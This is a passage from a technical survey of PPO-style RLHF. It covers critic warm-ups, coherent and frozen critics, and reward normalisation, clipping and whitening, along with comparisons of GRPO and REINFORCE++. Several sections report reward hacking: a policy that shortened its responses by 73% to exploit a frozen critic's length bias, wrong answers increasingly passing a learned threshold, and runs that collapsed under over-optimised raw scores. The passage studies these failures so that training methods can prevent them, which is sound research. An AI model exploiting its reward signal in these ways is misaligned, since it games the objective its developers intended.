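Critic warm-ups were already in use with learned reward models, including one of 50 iterations for InternLM2. For PPO-max, Zheng and colleagues trained the critic until its loss approached zero and found that this made training more stable. They recommend a warm-up instead of the usual learning-rate ramp, which gradually raises the learning rate from zero during the first steps. A ramp also limits the damage from an untrained critic by making the policy updates smaller, but those updates are still based on inaccurate advantage estimates.

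### What the critic learns first

During VC-PPO's warm-up, the critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues call the fast phase "range alignment", in which the predictions move to the right level. In the slow phase, which they call "knowledge injection", the critic learns which tokens make success more likely.

A simple calculation shows why the first phase is so fast. If a critic predicts the same number c for every text, its average squared error is

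(c − average return)² + variance of the returns.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the policy succeeds 30% of the time. The average return is −0.4 and the variance is 0.84. A critic that always predicts −5 has a loss of 22.0. Learning to predict −0.4 everywhere cuts the loss by 96%, to 0.84, but the critic still gives good and bad responses the same value. To get below 0.84, it has to predict higher values for easy prompts and promising partial responses.

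*Unlocking the Critic* describes a similar pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards. The critic trained alone for the first 30 steps. Its average prediction rose from −5.5 to the average return within about 20 steps, but the spread of its predictions kept narrowing long afterwards, so training the critic alone corrected little beyond the average.

Explained variance measures what the critic knows beyond the level. For returns G and predictions V, it is

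EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G).

A perfect predictor scores 1, and a negative score means that subtracting the predictions makes the returns vary more. A critic that always predicts the same value scores 0, even if that value is −5, so the program also has to monitor the loss.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show why zero is the important threshold when λ = 1. Let A be the variance of the critic's errors, B the variance of the true values across states, and N the noise from sampling the rest of the response. If the critic's errors are independent of that noise, then

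EV = (B − A) / (B + N).

Subtracting the critic's predictions from the returns gives advantages with variance N + A, while subtracting the average return gives N + B. The critic therefore gives lower variance than a constant baseline exactly when its explained variance is positive.

Even a high explained variance does not show that the critic can judge individual steps. After reading 256 tokens, the fully trained critic in *Unlocking the Critic* ranked eventually correct responses above wrong ones 96% of the time across all problems, but only 53% of the time among responses to the same problem. At that point, its scores mostly reflected how hard the problem was. By 4,096 tokens, its accuracy among responses to the same problem had risen to 84%.

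### How long the warm-up should last

Yuan and colleagues started PPO from critics saved after 50, 100 and 150 warm-up steps and tested each policy after 100 steps of training on problems with verifiable rewards.

| Test | 50 warm-up steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, single attempt (%) | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME, any of 32 attempts (%) | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA (%) | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
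| Codeforces | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

They recommend 100 steps and suggest that the critic may overfit after that. But only the single-attempt AIME score fell noticeably between 100 and 150 steps, and AIME has few problems. Scores in all four rows improved from 50 to 100 steps, so the table is better evidence that 50 steps were too few than that 150 were too many. It also suggests that the slow phase matters for the policy.

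Pan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two grid-world games, Sokoban and FrozenLake, with an automatic reward for success. On Sokoban without a warm-up, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, during which the gradients were large and the success rate was low and unstable. Training the critic alone for 200 steps made later learning faster and steadier in both games. Ignoring the critic for the first 25 or 50 steps and subtracting the average return instead did the same, without freezing the policy. Pan and colleagues also added random noise to a converged critic's predictions, and performance fell as the noise increased, which is good evidence that an inaccurate critic harms the policy directly.

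*T1* (2026), which trains agents for long tasks in a computer terminal, shows how poorly a critic can perform without a warm-up. With a dense reward and λ = 1, the critic's explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative in 30 of 58 logged steps. After a warm-up of one pass through a training set, it never went negative and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86. The warm-up also trained the policy, but only the critic was kept, so the critic learned from a changing policy and not just from the one that PPO started with.

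A weak initial policy rarely writes long, correct responses, so a critic trained only on its output has few examples of them to learn from and may undervalue long reasoning. *S3AC* therefore warms up the critic on responses pooled from policies of different strengths, each scored with a verifiable reward of 1 or −1. In its comparison, this improved the critic's early predictions and the policy's progress more than using the initial policy alone. The pooled data do not match any single policy, so the critic continues to train on new responses during PPO, at five times the policy's learning rate.

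*S3AC* also reports that when a critic has a new output layer, that layer's gradient is much larger than the rest of the network's. Training programs usually limit the norm of the whole gradient, often to 1. If the output layer's gradient has norm 50 and the rest has norm 0.5, this limit shrinks both about fiftyfold, and the inner layers barely learn. *S3AC* raises the critic's limit to 10, which would shrink both only about fivefold in this example.

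### The cost of freezing the policy

During a warm-up, the policy learns nothing from the responses it writes. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that this loss can outweigh the benefit. Nikulkov trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on general instructions with a learned reward model, in batches of 1,024 responses. A critic that started from the reward model needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Freezing the policy for 25 steps gave the critic time to do so, but the resulting policy did clearly worse than policies trained from the first step. Nikulkov attributes this to the frozen steps wasting data that the policy could have learned from.

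This result and VC-PPO's seem to conflict because the two experiments count the warm-up differently. Nikulkov's comparison includes it in the length of the run, so the policy that was frozen during warm-up received 25 fewer updates. VC-PPO's table appears to count only the PPO steps after the warm-up. Leaving out the warm-up is reasonable if researchers reuse one saved critic for many runs, but not if they train only once. In a run as short as InstructGPT's 500 iterations, a 50-iteration warm-up would use a tenth of the rollouts.

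A bad critic was also less dangerous in Nikulkov's setup than in VC-PPO's failing baseline. Nikulkov used λ = 1 and responses of at most 1,024 tokens. With λ = 1, the critic's errors add noise but no bias, and large batches average out much of the noise. VC-PPO's baseline combined λ = 0.95 with responses of several thousand tokens, and in that setting a bad critic can push the policy in the wrong direction.

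| Study | Reward | Warm-up | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Learned | Until the critic's loss approached zero | More stable training |
| Yuan and colleagues | Automatic check | 50, 100 or 150 steps | 100 or more steps better than 50 |
| Pan and colleagues | Automatic check | 200 steps | Faster and steadier learning |
| Nikulkov | Learned | 25 steps | Worse policy than without freezing |

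With a learned reward model, there is little reason to warm up the critic for long when responses are short and λ = 1, but there is more reason when λ is lower or responses are long.

### A reward model for partial responses

Nikulkov proposes avoiding the warm-up by training the reward model to predict its own final score from partial responses. The method, temporally coherent reward modelling, uses the same comparisons and architecture as an ordinary reward model and changes only the loss.

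Let vₖ be the model's output after k tokens of a response with K tokens, so that v_K is its score. The loss for a pair of responses is

loss = −log σ(v_K⁺ − v_K⁻) + 0.1 · S + 0.01 · L,
S = Σ (vₖ₋₁ − [vₖ])²,  L = Σ (vₖ − [v_K])².

The first term is the usual loss on the preferred and rejected responses. The sums run over the tokens of both responses. Square brackets mark values that the program treats as constants when it computes gradients. L pulls every earlier output towards the final score, just as a critic with λ = 1 learns from the observed return. S pulls each output towards the next one, as in critic training with λ = 0.

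The squared error is lowest when a prediction equals the average outcome. If half of the training responses that share a beginning score 2 and the other half score −1, the best prediction after that beginning is 0.5. A critic should also predict an average score, but over the policy's own continuations rather than those in the training data.

The extra terms need small weights. With L as the only extra term, accuracy on complete responses fell from 92.6% to 72.8% when its weight rose from 0 to 1. Nikulkov argues that treating the targets as constants protects the final score, but the paper's tables do not support this at large weights. At a weight of 1, accuracy was higher, at 83.8%, when the gradient could also change the targets.

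Nikulkov trained the models on the Skywork preference dataset and tested how often they chose the preferred response, given either the complete responses or only the first half of each.

| Base model | Ordinary, complete | Ordinary, first half | Coherent, complete | Coherent, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 84.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 90.4% | 74.3% |
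| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% |

Most of the ordinary reward models did little better than chance on the first halves of responses, which confirms that their early outputs are a poor starting point for a critic. The coherent models did much better on first halves without losing accuracy on complete responses. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, which were not in the training data, the coherent Llama model's accuracy fell to 62.6% for complete responses and 58.0% for first halves.

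The partial scores are not exact averages of the final score. The final score tended to be higher than a high partial score and lower than a low one. The model therefore does not use all the information in the text so far.

### Coherent reward models as critics

Nikulkov used the coherent Llama model as the critic in three ways: training all its weights further during PPO, freezing it completely, and freezing it while training only an adapter (a small set of added weights). The frozen version needs no separate critic, because one network supplies both the score and the predictions. To make this possible, Nikulkov put the KL penalty in the loss, so the critic did not have to predict future penalties.

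| Critic | What PPO trains in it | Peak GPU memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, separate | All weights | 75.1 GB | 66.4 s |
| Coherent, with adapter | The adapter | 54.9 GB | 67.7 s |
| Coherent, frozen | Nothing | 54.8 GB | 54.1 s |

A separate reward model scored the policies from all three versions about the same as those from ordinary PPO. The frozen critic also led to 26% less KL divergence, possibly because its predictions did not fluctuate during training. Gemini 3 Pro compared the adapter version's responses to 1,000 prompts with those of ordinary PPO. It chose the adapter version 33.7% of the time and ordinary PPO 34.3%. In the remaining comparisons, it declared a tie or its verdict changed with the order of the responses. A sample of this size could miss a difference of about five percentage points.

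The results support freezing the critic to save memory, but they are a lenient test of the critic. At λ = 1, the policy still learns from the score of each complete response and the critic only supplies a baseline, so even a rather inaccurate frozen critic could lead to a good policy. With λ below 1, the critic's errors would bias the updates, and a frozen critic gets no further training to correct them.

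### Replacing the reward with a pretrained critic

In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang and colleagues propose decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO), which relies much more heavily on a frozen critic. DVPO trains a network on preference data to predict the action value of each possible next token, meaning the return after choosing it. The training target for one token is its reward plus the network's prediction for the next token, so training gradually spreads the final score back to earlier tokens. The data come from UltraFeedback, in which several models answer each prompt and every answer has a score.

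During policy training, DVPO uses the frozen network's output for each sampled token as that token's advantage. It needs no reward model at this stage and does not score complete responses. An error in the network is therefore an error in the training objective, whereas PPO at λ = 1 would still use the observed score to correct it.

Huang and colleagues justify this with an equivalence argument. Its premises are:

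1. On the preference data, the reward model's output differs from the true reward by only a small amount.
2. The action values that one can derive from this reward model for the current policy are within a small error ε of the true ones.
3. The pretrained network's action values are also within ε of the true ones.
4. No new human feedback arrives during training.

If both sets of action values are within ε of the truth, they differ from each other by at most 2ε. Subtracting the same baseline from both does not change this difference. The policy gradient is the average of each advantage times ∇log π, so the difference between the two gradients also shrinks to zero as ε does.

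The calculation is correct, but premise 3 assumes most of the disputed claim that preference data can teach a network the values of the current policy. The premises are also about texts in the preference data, while the gradient averages over texts that the policy writes.

The calculation does not use premise 4, which supports a more informal argument about what the critic can learn. A critic trained on a fixed reward model's scores cannot learn anything new about what people prefer, because the reward model got all its information from the preference data. But a value also depends on how the policy will continue, and the critic can learn this from fresh rollouts, which contain information missing from the preference data.

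In the earlier summary example, an unfinished text had a value of 1.7 under a policy that goes on to include the main point 90% of the time. If the models in the preference data include it only half of the time, the frozen pretrained network values the same text at 0.5. If the policy could instead choose an opening that always leads to a score of 1, the network would rate that opening higher and train the policy away from the better choice. A critic trained on new rollouts would learn the value of 1.7.

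DVPO's network also takes other responses from the policy as input, which may make up for this if the policy resembles the policies in the data. These responses are less likely to help late in training, when the policy may write unlike any policy in the data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed guidance may fail if conditions change greatly, and suggest periodically updating the network with new preference data.

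### DVPO's results

The researchers compared DVPO with PPO on three benchmarks that use language models as judges. MT-Bench gives scores up to 10, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 report win rates in per cent. Each cell gives the results before reinforcement learning, after PPO and after DVPO.

| Starting model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, after SFT | 5.22 / 5.33 / 5.73 | 10.4 / 13.5 / 15.1 | 8.2 / 11.5 / 12.3 |
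| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 4.87 / 4.98 / 5.01 | 10.3 / 11.7 / 11.8 | 9.8 / 11.1 / 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 6.60 / 6.55 / 6.79 | 12.6 / 19.4 / 24.7 | 17.1 / 19.6 / 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6.90 / 7.55 / 7.72 | 20.6 / 36.3 / 39.2 | 34.4 / 35.0 / 42.6 |

DVPO outscored every other method in the study, including the critic-free ones, in every column for every model. Its lead over PPO was negligible for Llama 3 8B after SFT but large on AlpacaEval 2 for the two Instruct models. The PPO baseline may not have been strong, though. The paper lists a batch size of 8 with four passes over each batch, while most of the earlier RLHF studies used batches of several hundred. Even if 8 is the number per GPU, the eight GPUs would have processed only 64 responses at a time.

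DVPO's efficiency gains are more certain. With Llama 3 8B, it cut memory per GPU from 79.0 to 60.5 GB and time per step from 70 to 48 seconds.

The critics were compared directly by how often each gave a good response a higher average value than a bad one. On held-out UltraFeedback data with Llama 3 8B, DVPO's critic did so 68.1% of the time, and the critic from the end of PPO training did so 60.6% of the time. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 64.5% and 57.6%. Both critics did worse on Anthropic's dialogues, but DVPO's was still more accurate, at 63.3% against 57.5% with Llama.

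This test suits DVPO's network better than PPO's critic. DVPO's network learned from responses by many different models, like those in the test, whereas PPO's critic learned to predict the returns of one policy. Ranking other models' responses is closer to a reward model's task than to a critic's. A test of the critic's own task would compare each prediction with the average return of several continuations sampled from the current policy.

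### A frozen critic trained on verifiable rewards

*Unlocking the Critic* also trains a policy without outside rewards, but its critic first learns from automatic checks of the policy's own answers. The paper froze the critic after 800 steps of ordinary PPO, which used about 560,000 checked responses, and then continued training the policy from step 700. The critic had already trained on the policy's answers from steps 700 to 800 of the original run, so its training data matched the policy much more closely than DVPO's preference data can.

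The critic's prediction at the end of a response is now the basis for the reward, and its earlier predictions are the baseline. Using the raw prediction as the reward failed because, among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower values. The policy learned to exploit this and shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps.

The researchers therefore corrected the prediction for length and turned it into a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. They set the correction and the threshold using 512 checked responses, on which the reward agreed with the automatic check 93.4% of the time. One policy trained on the length-corrected prediction without the threshold reached 29.2% on AIME 2026, above the 25.0% peak of PPO with automatic checks, but later fell below PPO. The threshold prevents the policy from gaining more reward by raising a prediction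 that is already high.

After 300 steps with the thresholded reward, the policy averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 41.8% for PPO with automatic checks. Both methods improved only slightly on the starting policy's 40.0%, so their similar results are only modest evidence that the critic can replace the checks. Freezing the critic reduced the time per step from 582 to 421 seconds, not counting the time spent training it beforehand.

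A frozen critic used in this way is a learned reward model, and the policy gradually exploited it. At the start, the share of responses that earned a reward was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap had grown to 4.5 to 5.4 points. The critic still ranked responses about as accurately as before, but more wrong answers passed the fixed threshold. When automatic checks supplied the reward for a random half of the responses, the gap was 1.3 points at the end.

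## Normalising rewards and advantages

A program can shift, divide or clip the numbers at several points between the reward model's output and the policy update. Researchers use "normalisation", "scaling" and "whitening" loosely for at least five operations. These operations have similar formulas but different effects, partly because some come before the KL penalty and others after it.

In the table, R is the reward model's score, rₜ is a token's reward including its KL penalty, and Âₜ is the token's advantage. In each row, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers concerned.

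| Operation | Formula | Place in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | R − m, with m from reference responses | Once, after reward model training |
| Division by a running standard deviation | R / s | After scoring, before the KL penalty |
| Clipping | clip((R − m) / s, −δ, δ) | After scoring, before the KL penalty |
| Reward whitening | (rₜ − m) / s + m | After the KL penalty, before GAE |
| Advantage whitening | (Âₜ − m) / s | After GAE, before the policy update |

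### Shifting and scaling the score

Huang and colleagues set the offset by scoring all the reference summaries with the trained reward model and subtracting the average score from the bias of its output layer. If the references average 3, a summary that scored 4 now scores 1. This shift doesn't change the optimal policy by itself, but it does change how the fixed −1 given to unfinished responses compares with other scores, and it changes the effect of any nonlinear function applied to the scores.

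OpenAI's 2019 code also changed the scale of the rewards. According to a separate study by Huang and colleagues, the code scored responses from the pretrained model and used the scores' mean m and standard deviation s to set a gain g = 1/s and a bias b = −m/s, so that g · R + b had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For example, if the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5. The code did this both before and after training the reward model, to keep the scale consistent.

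A running standard deviation instead uses the scores seen so far during PPO. Dividing the scores by s has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by s, because that policy depends only on the ratio of the score to β. The four-token response from the earlier examples had a score of 1.0 and total penalties of 0.03. If s is 2, the score becomes 0.5 and the penalties stay at 0.03, so they are twice as large relative to the score. The return is then 0.47, half of what the original score would give with β doubled to 0.1.

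Dividing the score by s makes a given β mean roughly the same thing for different reward models. But s keeps changing, so the effective penalty changes too. If the policy's scores become more alike and s falls from 2 to 1, the effective β halves, even though β is still set to 0.05 in the program. The blog post *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* shows that normalising the score with fixed statistics has the same effect as changing β.

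### Clipping the score

Clipping changes the objective in a way that no choice of β can reproduce. Suppose that earlier scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and that the limit δ is 0.3. Responses that score between 0.4 and 1.6 still receive different rewards, but a response that scores 5 receives the same 0.3 as one that scores 1.6. The policy therefore gains nothing from finding text with extreme scores, but it also gains nothing from real improvements above 1.6. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 76% of responses receive a reward of either −0.3 or 0.3, so the reward is almost two-valued.

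Zheng and colleagues tested these operations on dialogue with a learned reward model. Dividing the scores by a running standard deviation did not help, and PPO's training curves looked much the same without it. This makes sense if the runs had no KL penalty, which the researchers tested separately. The division could then change only the overall size of the rewards, and advantage whitening removes that size from the policy update. Adam, the usual optimiser, also largely removes it by dividing each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

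Normalising and clipping the scores steadied training, but even a clipping threshold of δ = 0.3 only delayed the collapse. Runs with a larger δ drifted further from the initial policy and reached higher scores late in training. The researchers recommend combining a loose clip with other constraints. Their PPO-max normalises and clips the score using historical statistics, then adds the KL penalty.

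Clipping only delays the problem, perhaps because its limits move. If the policy raises its average score from 1 to 3 and the historical mean follows, the upper limit rises from 1.6 to 3.6. The policy can then keep raising its score as it moves into a region where the reward model is unreliable.

### Bounded transformations of the score

A fixed curve can set a limit that does not move with the policy. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose that the reward should have bounds, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

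reward = σ(R − R_ref),

where R_ref is the score of a response that the reference model wrote to the same prompt. This is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that a labeler would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. PPO then maximises a predicted win rate.

| Score above the reference response | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR reward | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.982 | 0.993 |

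The first point of score above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, and the fifth adds only 0.011. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a response by about 100 for the first point and 1.25 for the fifth. If the score were used directly as the reward, every point would multiply the odds by 485 million. Small errors among very high scores therefore affect the optimal policy much less.

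The bound also limits how far the optimal policy can drift from the reference model. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the average PAR reward is 0.5. Training can raise it by at most 0.5, so at β = 0.05 the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 10 nats. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005, which raises this limit to 100 nats.

Subtracting R_ref matters because the sigmoid is steep only near zero. If typical responses to a prompt score 5, σ(R) is already 0.993, so better responses can barely increase the reward. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a sigmoid without this subtraction did much worse. A single reference response per prompt worked about as well as the average over ten.

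The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B for one epoch with PPO and a learned reward model. The language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained model's responses with those of the SFT model on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length. It also scored the trained model's responses out of 10 on MT-Bench.

| Treatment of the score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
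| SFT model, no PPO | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| None | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clip to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Normalising or clipping rewards with running statistics did not prevent over-optimisation at all. The logarithm of a sigmoid, which has an upper bound but no lower one, only partly prevented it. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum kept every reward between 0 and 1 and worked nearly as well as PAR, but its win rate declined in a second epoch, while PAR's stayed high.

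Some of this advantage may come from a stronger penalty. PAR's curve has a slope of at most 0.25, so raising the score by one point raises the reward by at most a quarter of a point. With the same β, the penalty is therefore at least four times as strong relative to the score. When Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 without any transformation, the score fell and the win rate improved. A comparison at one small β cannot fully separate the effect of the curve's shape from the effect of a stronger penalty.

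Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the critic, which predicts returns poorly when rewards are large. They prove that with PAR the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². At their γ of 0.999 this bound is a million, and at γ = 1 there is no bound, so the theorem explains little of the benefit. A simpler and more useful bound is that, without penalties or discounting, the return lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25. But the size of the critic's targets cannot be the whole explanation, because normalising by the standard deviation also limits the typical size of the returns, and it failed completely.

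In further PPO runs on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, training on the raw score collapsed with Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while training with PAR stayed stable. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward. PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. Llama's win rate fell from 0.68 to 0.52 when trained on the raw score and ended near 0.62 with PAR. Qwen's win rate ended slightly higher with the raw score, at 0.84 compared with 0.81 for PAR.

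PAR barely improved the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so it matters less when researchers stop training. They can also stop when the training reward levels off, without repeatedly judging responses. The reward model's predicted win rates matched the judge's up to about 0.8, or a reward 1.4 points above the reference, but were unreliable beyond that.

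### Whitening the rewards of all tokens

Reward whitening comes after the KL penalty, when every token has a reward. Dividing all the rewards by one number scales the score and the penalties together, so the effective β does not change. Subtracting a mean is more dangerous at this stage because it shifts the reward of every token, which penalises or rewards longer responses.

Treated as a whole batch, the rewards of the four-token response have a mean of 0.2425 and a standard deviation of 0.435.

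| Token | Reward | Divided only | Whitened, mean kept | Whitened, mean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.34 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.36 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 2.29 | 1.97 | 1.73 |
| Sum | 0.97 | 2.23 | 0.97 | 0 |

Subtracting the mean lowers each token's reward by 0.56 compared with division alone, so a policy could raise its return by writing shorter responses, even if its score stayed the same. This is a good reason to keep the mean, as OpenAI's code does, although Huang and colleagues don't explain the choice in either of their studies.

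Keeping the mean does not remove the charge completely, however. The function first subtracts the mean, then divides, and then adds the original mean back instead of the divided one. Compared with simple division, every token's reward therefore changes by

m − m / s = m · (1 − 1 / s).

In the example, this subtracts 0.32 from each token's reward. More realistically, suppose every summary in a batch has 30 tokens and a score of 3, and the KL penalties are negligible. The mean reward per token is then 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.54, so 0.086 is subtracted for each token. Measured in the original score, ten extra tokens lower the total by about 0.46 points. With the mean removed, they would lower it by a full point. If the average reward is negative and s is still below 1, each extra token adds to the total instead, which favours longer summaries.

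This constant was harmless in the 2019 style tasks. The policy always sampled 24 tokens, so the constant added up to the same total for every response. When summaries differ in length, the total varies, and the same function can affect what the policy learns.

*The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* also does not account for the effect on length. The post argues that the critic can offset the constant by learning roughly how many tokens remain, and that advantage whitening then removes the change of scale. The second claim is right, but the critic can correct only for the expected number of remaining tokens. If a choice leads to ten more tokens than expected, its advantage still falls by ten times the constant, and PPO makes that choice less likely.

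Huang and colleagues compared PPO with and without reward whitening on Reddit summaries, using learned reward models and a form of whitening that keeps the mean reward. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 rated them above the reference summaries less often. A per-token penalty is a plausible cause, since this form of whitening introduces one whenever the average reward is positive and s is below 1, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

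Summaries of equal length were about equally good with and without whitening. The lower win rate with whitening may therefore reflect only length, since GPT-3.5 generally preferred longer summaries. Huang and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3.5 is biased towards length or longer summaries serve readers better. In either case, their results give no reason to whiten the rewards, and dividing the rewards by their standard deviation without subtracting the mean would avoid the penalty on length.

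### Whitening the advantages

Advantage whitening removes the mean, which is safe at this stage because the program has already added up the rewards. The constant subtracted from each token's advantage acts as a baseline and does not accumulate over later tokens.

At λ = 1, the advantages of the four-token response were 0.47, 0.38, 0.575 and 0.195. Their mean is 0.405 and their standard deviation 0.14, so whitening turns them into 0.47, −0.18, 1.22 and −1.51. Doubling the rewards and the critic's predictions would double the advantages but leave the whitened values the same. The second and fourth tokens' advantages change sign because this example treats one response as the whole batch. In a batch of hundreds of responses with an accurate critic, the mean is close to zero and few signs change.

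Whitening therefore makes the policy's learning rate less dependent on the reward model's scale, and it fixes the size of the policy loss relative to other terms in the loss, such as an entropy bonus or the next-word training in PPO-ptx. It cannot undo a change in the effective β, because the score and the penalties have already been added together. It also doesn't help the critic, which still has to predict the original returns. If the rewards double, the critic's squared error becomes four times as large until the critic adapts.

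A drawback of whitening is that it scales small advantages up to the size of large ones. If the policy has little left to learn and the advantages are mostly noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, it multiplies them by 50.

Programs also differ in which tokens they use to compute the mean and standard deviation. OpenAI's 2019 code whitened each minibatch separately. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open training framework, uses the whole batch across all processors and lists this among its techniques for stabilising PPO. A minibatch of 32 responses gives a noisier mean and standard deviation than a batch of 1,024, so the same advantage can be weighted differently depending on its minibatch.

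Zheng and colleagues also tried clipping the whitened advantages. A tight limit stabilised training much as clipping the score did, but was harder to tune, so they recommend limiting the rewards instead.

### Statistics from one prompt or from the whole batch

In PPO, the critic accounts for the difficulty of each prompt before the advantages are whitened. GRPO has no critic, so it samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead.

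The method has two versions. The plain version can use a single response per prompt, and normalises all advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. The version with a baseline samples several responses per prompt and subtracts their mean reward from each one's reward, then normalises the results over the batch in the same way.

Suppose a batch contains four responses to each of two prompts. The responses to prompt A score 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and the responses to prompt B score −1, 1, 1 and 3.

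| Response | GRPO | REINFORCE++ with baseline | Plain REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, best (2.1) | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| A, worst (1.9) | −1.41 | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| B, best (3) | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| B, worst (−1) | −1.41 | −2.00 | −2.23 |

GRPO treats a lead of 0.1 points over the group's average like a lead of 2 points. Under the reward model's loss, the first corresponds to a 52.5% chance that a labeler prefers the response to an average one, and the second to 88%. The baseline and plain versions both keep this difference, but the plain version gives even the worst response to prompt A a positive advantage because prompt A has higher scores overall. This offset does not bias the update on average, but it adds noise.

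Hu and colleagues give three arguments against dividing by the group's standard deviation. One is their claim that the advantages explode when all responses in a group score nearly the same, because the standard deviation approaches zero. But the differences in the numerator shrink as well, so no advantage in a group of n responses can exceed √(n − 1), which is 1.7 for four responses and 2.6 for eight. The real problem, shown in the table, is that nearly equal scores produce advantages as large as those from clearly different scores.

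This problem is worse with learned reward models than with verifiable rewards. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* points out that a group of up to 16 responses with rewards of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at least 0.24 unless all the rewards are equal. The standard deviation also cannot exceed 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of about two at most. With a reward model, this factor has no limit because the scores can be arbitrarily close together.

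The second argument is a proof that GRPO's advantage is biased. GRPO divides each response's lead over the group's mean score by the group's standard deviation. An unusually good response raises that standard deviation, so large leads shrink more than small ones. When the standard deviation is computed over a batch of 1,024 responses, one response hardly affects it and this bias nearly disappears. But the proof assumes that scores vary equally for all prompts. When they do not, GRPO also gives different prompts different weights, and larger groups do not remove that effect.

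With rewards of 0 or 1, this weighting has a simple form. Let p be the share of correct responses in a group, so that the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(p(1 − p)). Let Δ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses minus the average over the wrong ones. The group's update is σ Δ if advantages are divided by σ, and σ² Δ if they are not. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives GRPO's σ Δ and attributes the change in the objective to the treatment of the standard deviation rather than the baseline. A group with one correct answer in 16 gets 48% of the weight of an evenly split group with the division, and 23% without it. Dividing by σ thus gives very easy and very hard problems more influence, though still less than evenly split ones.

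The third argument is that comparing responses only within a group encourages overfitting to particular prompts. Hu and colleagues support it with experiments, only one of which used a learned reward model.

| Test | Reward in training | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-Arena-Hard, general instructions | Learned | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025, 16 attempts, after training on 30 AIME 2024 problems | Automatic check | 0.4 | 40.0 |
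| Logic puzzles, average | Automatic check | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| AIME 2024, after training on MATH | Automatic check | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| MATH-500, after training on MATH | Automatic check | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, average | Automatic check | 22.6 | 24.1 (with baseline) |

In the test with a learned reward model, Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts. REINFORCE++ sampled one response per prompt and GRPO sampled four. The two methods tied on final score. GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose faster, which Hu and colleagues interpret as exploitation of the reward model. But the methods also differed in the number of responses per prompt and in how they applied the KL penalty, so the result does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

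The largest difference came from training on only 30 problems. GRPO solved 95% of them and REINFORCE++ 71%, so GRPO had fitted the training problems much more closely by the time of the test. With the larger MATH training set, the differences were only one or two points, and REINFORCE++ was not always ahead. On the tool-use problems, PPO with a critic averaged 21.9, below both critic-free methods.

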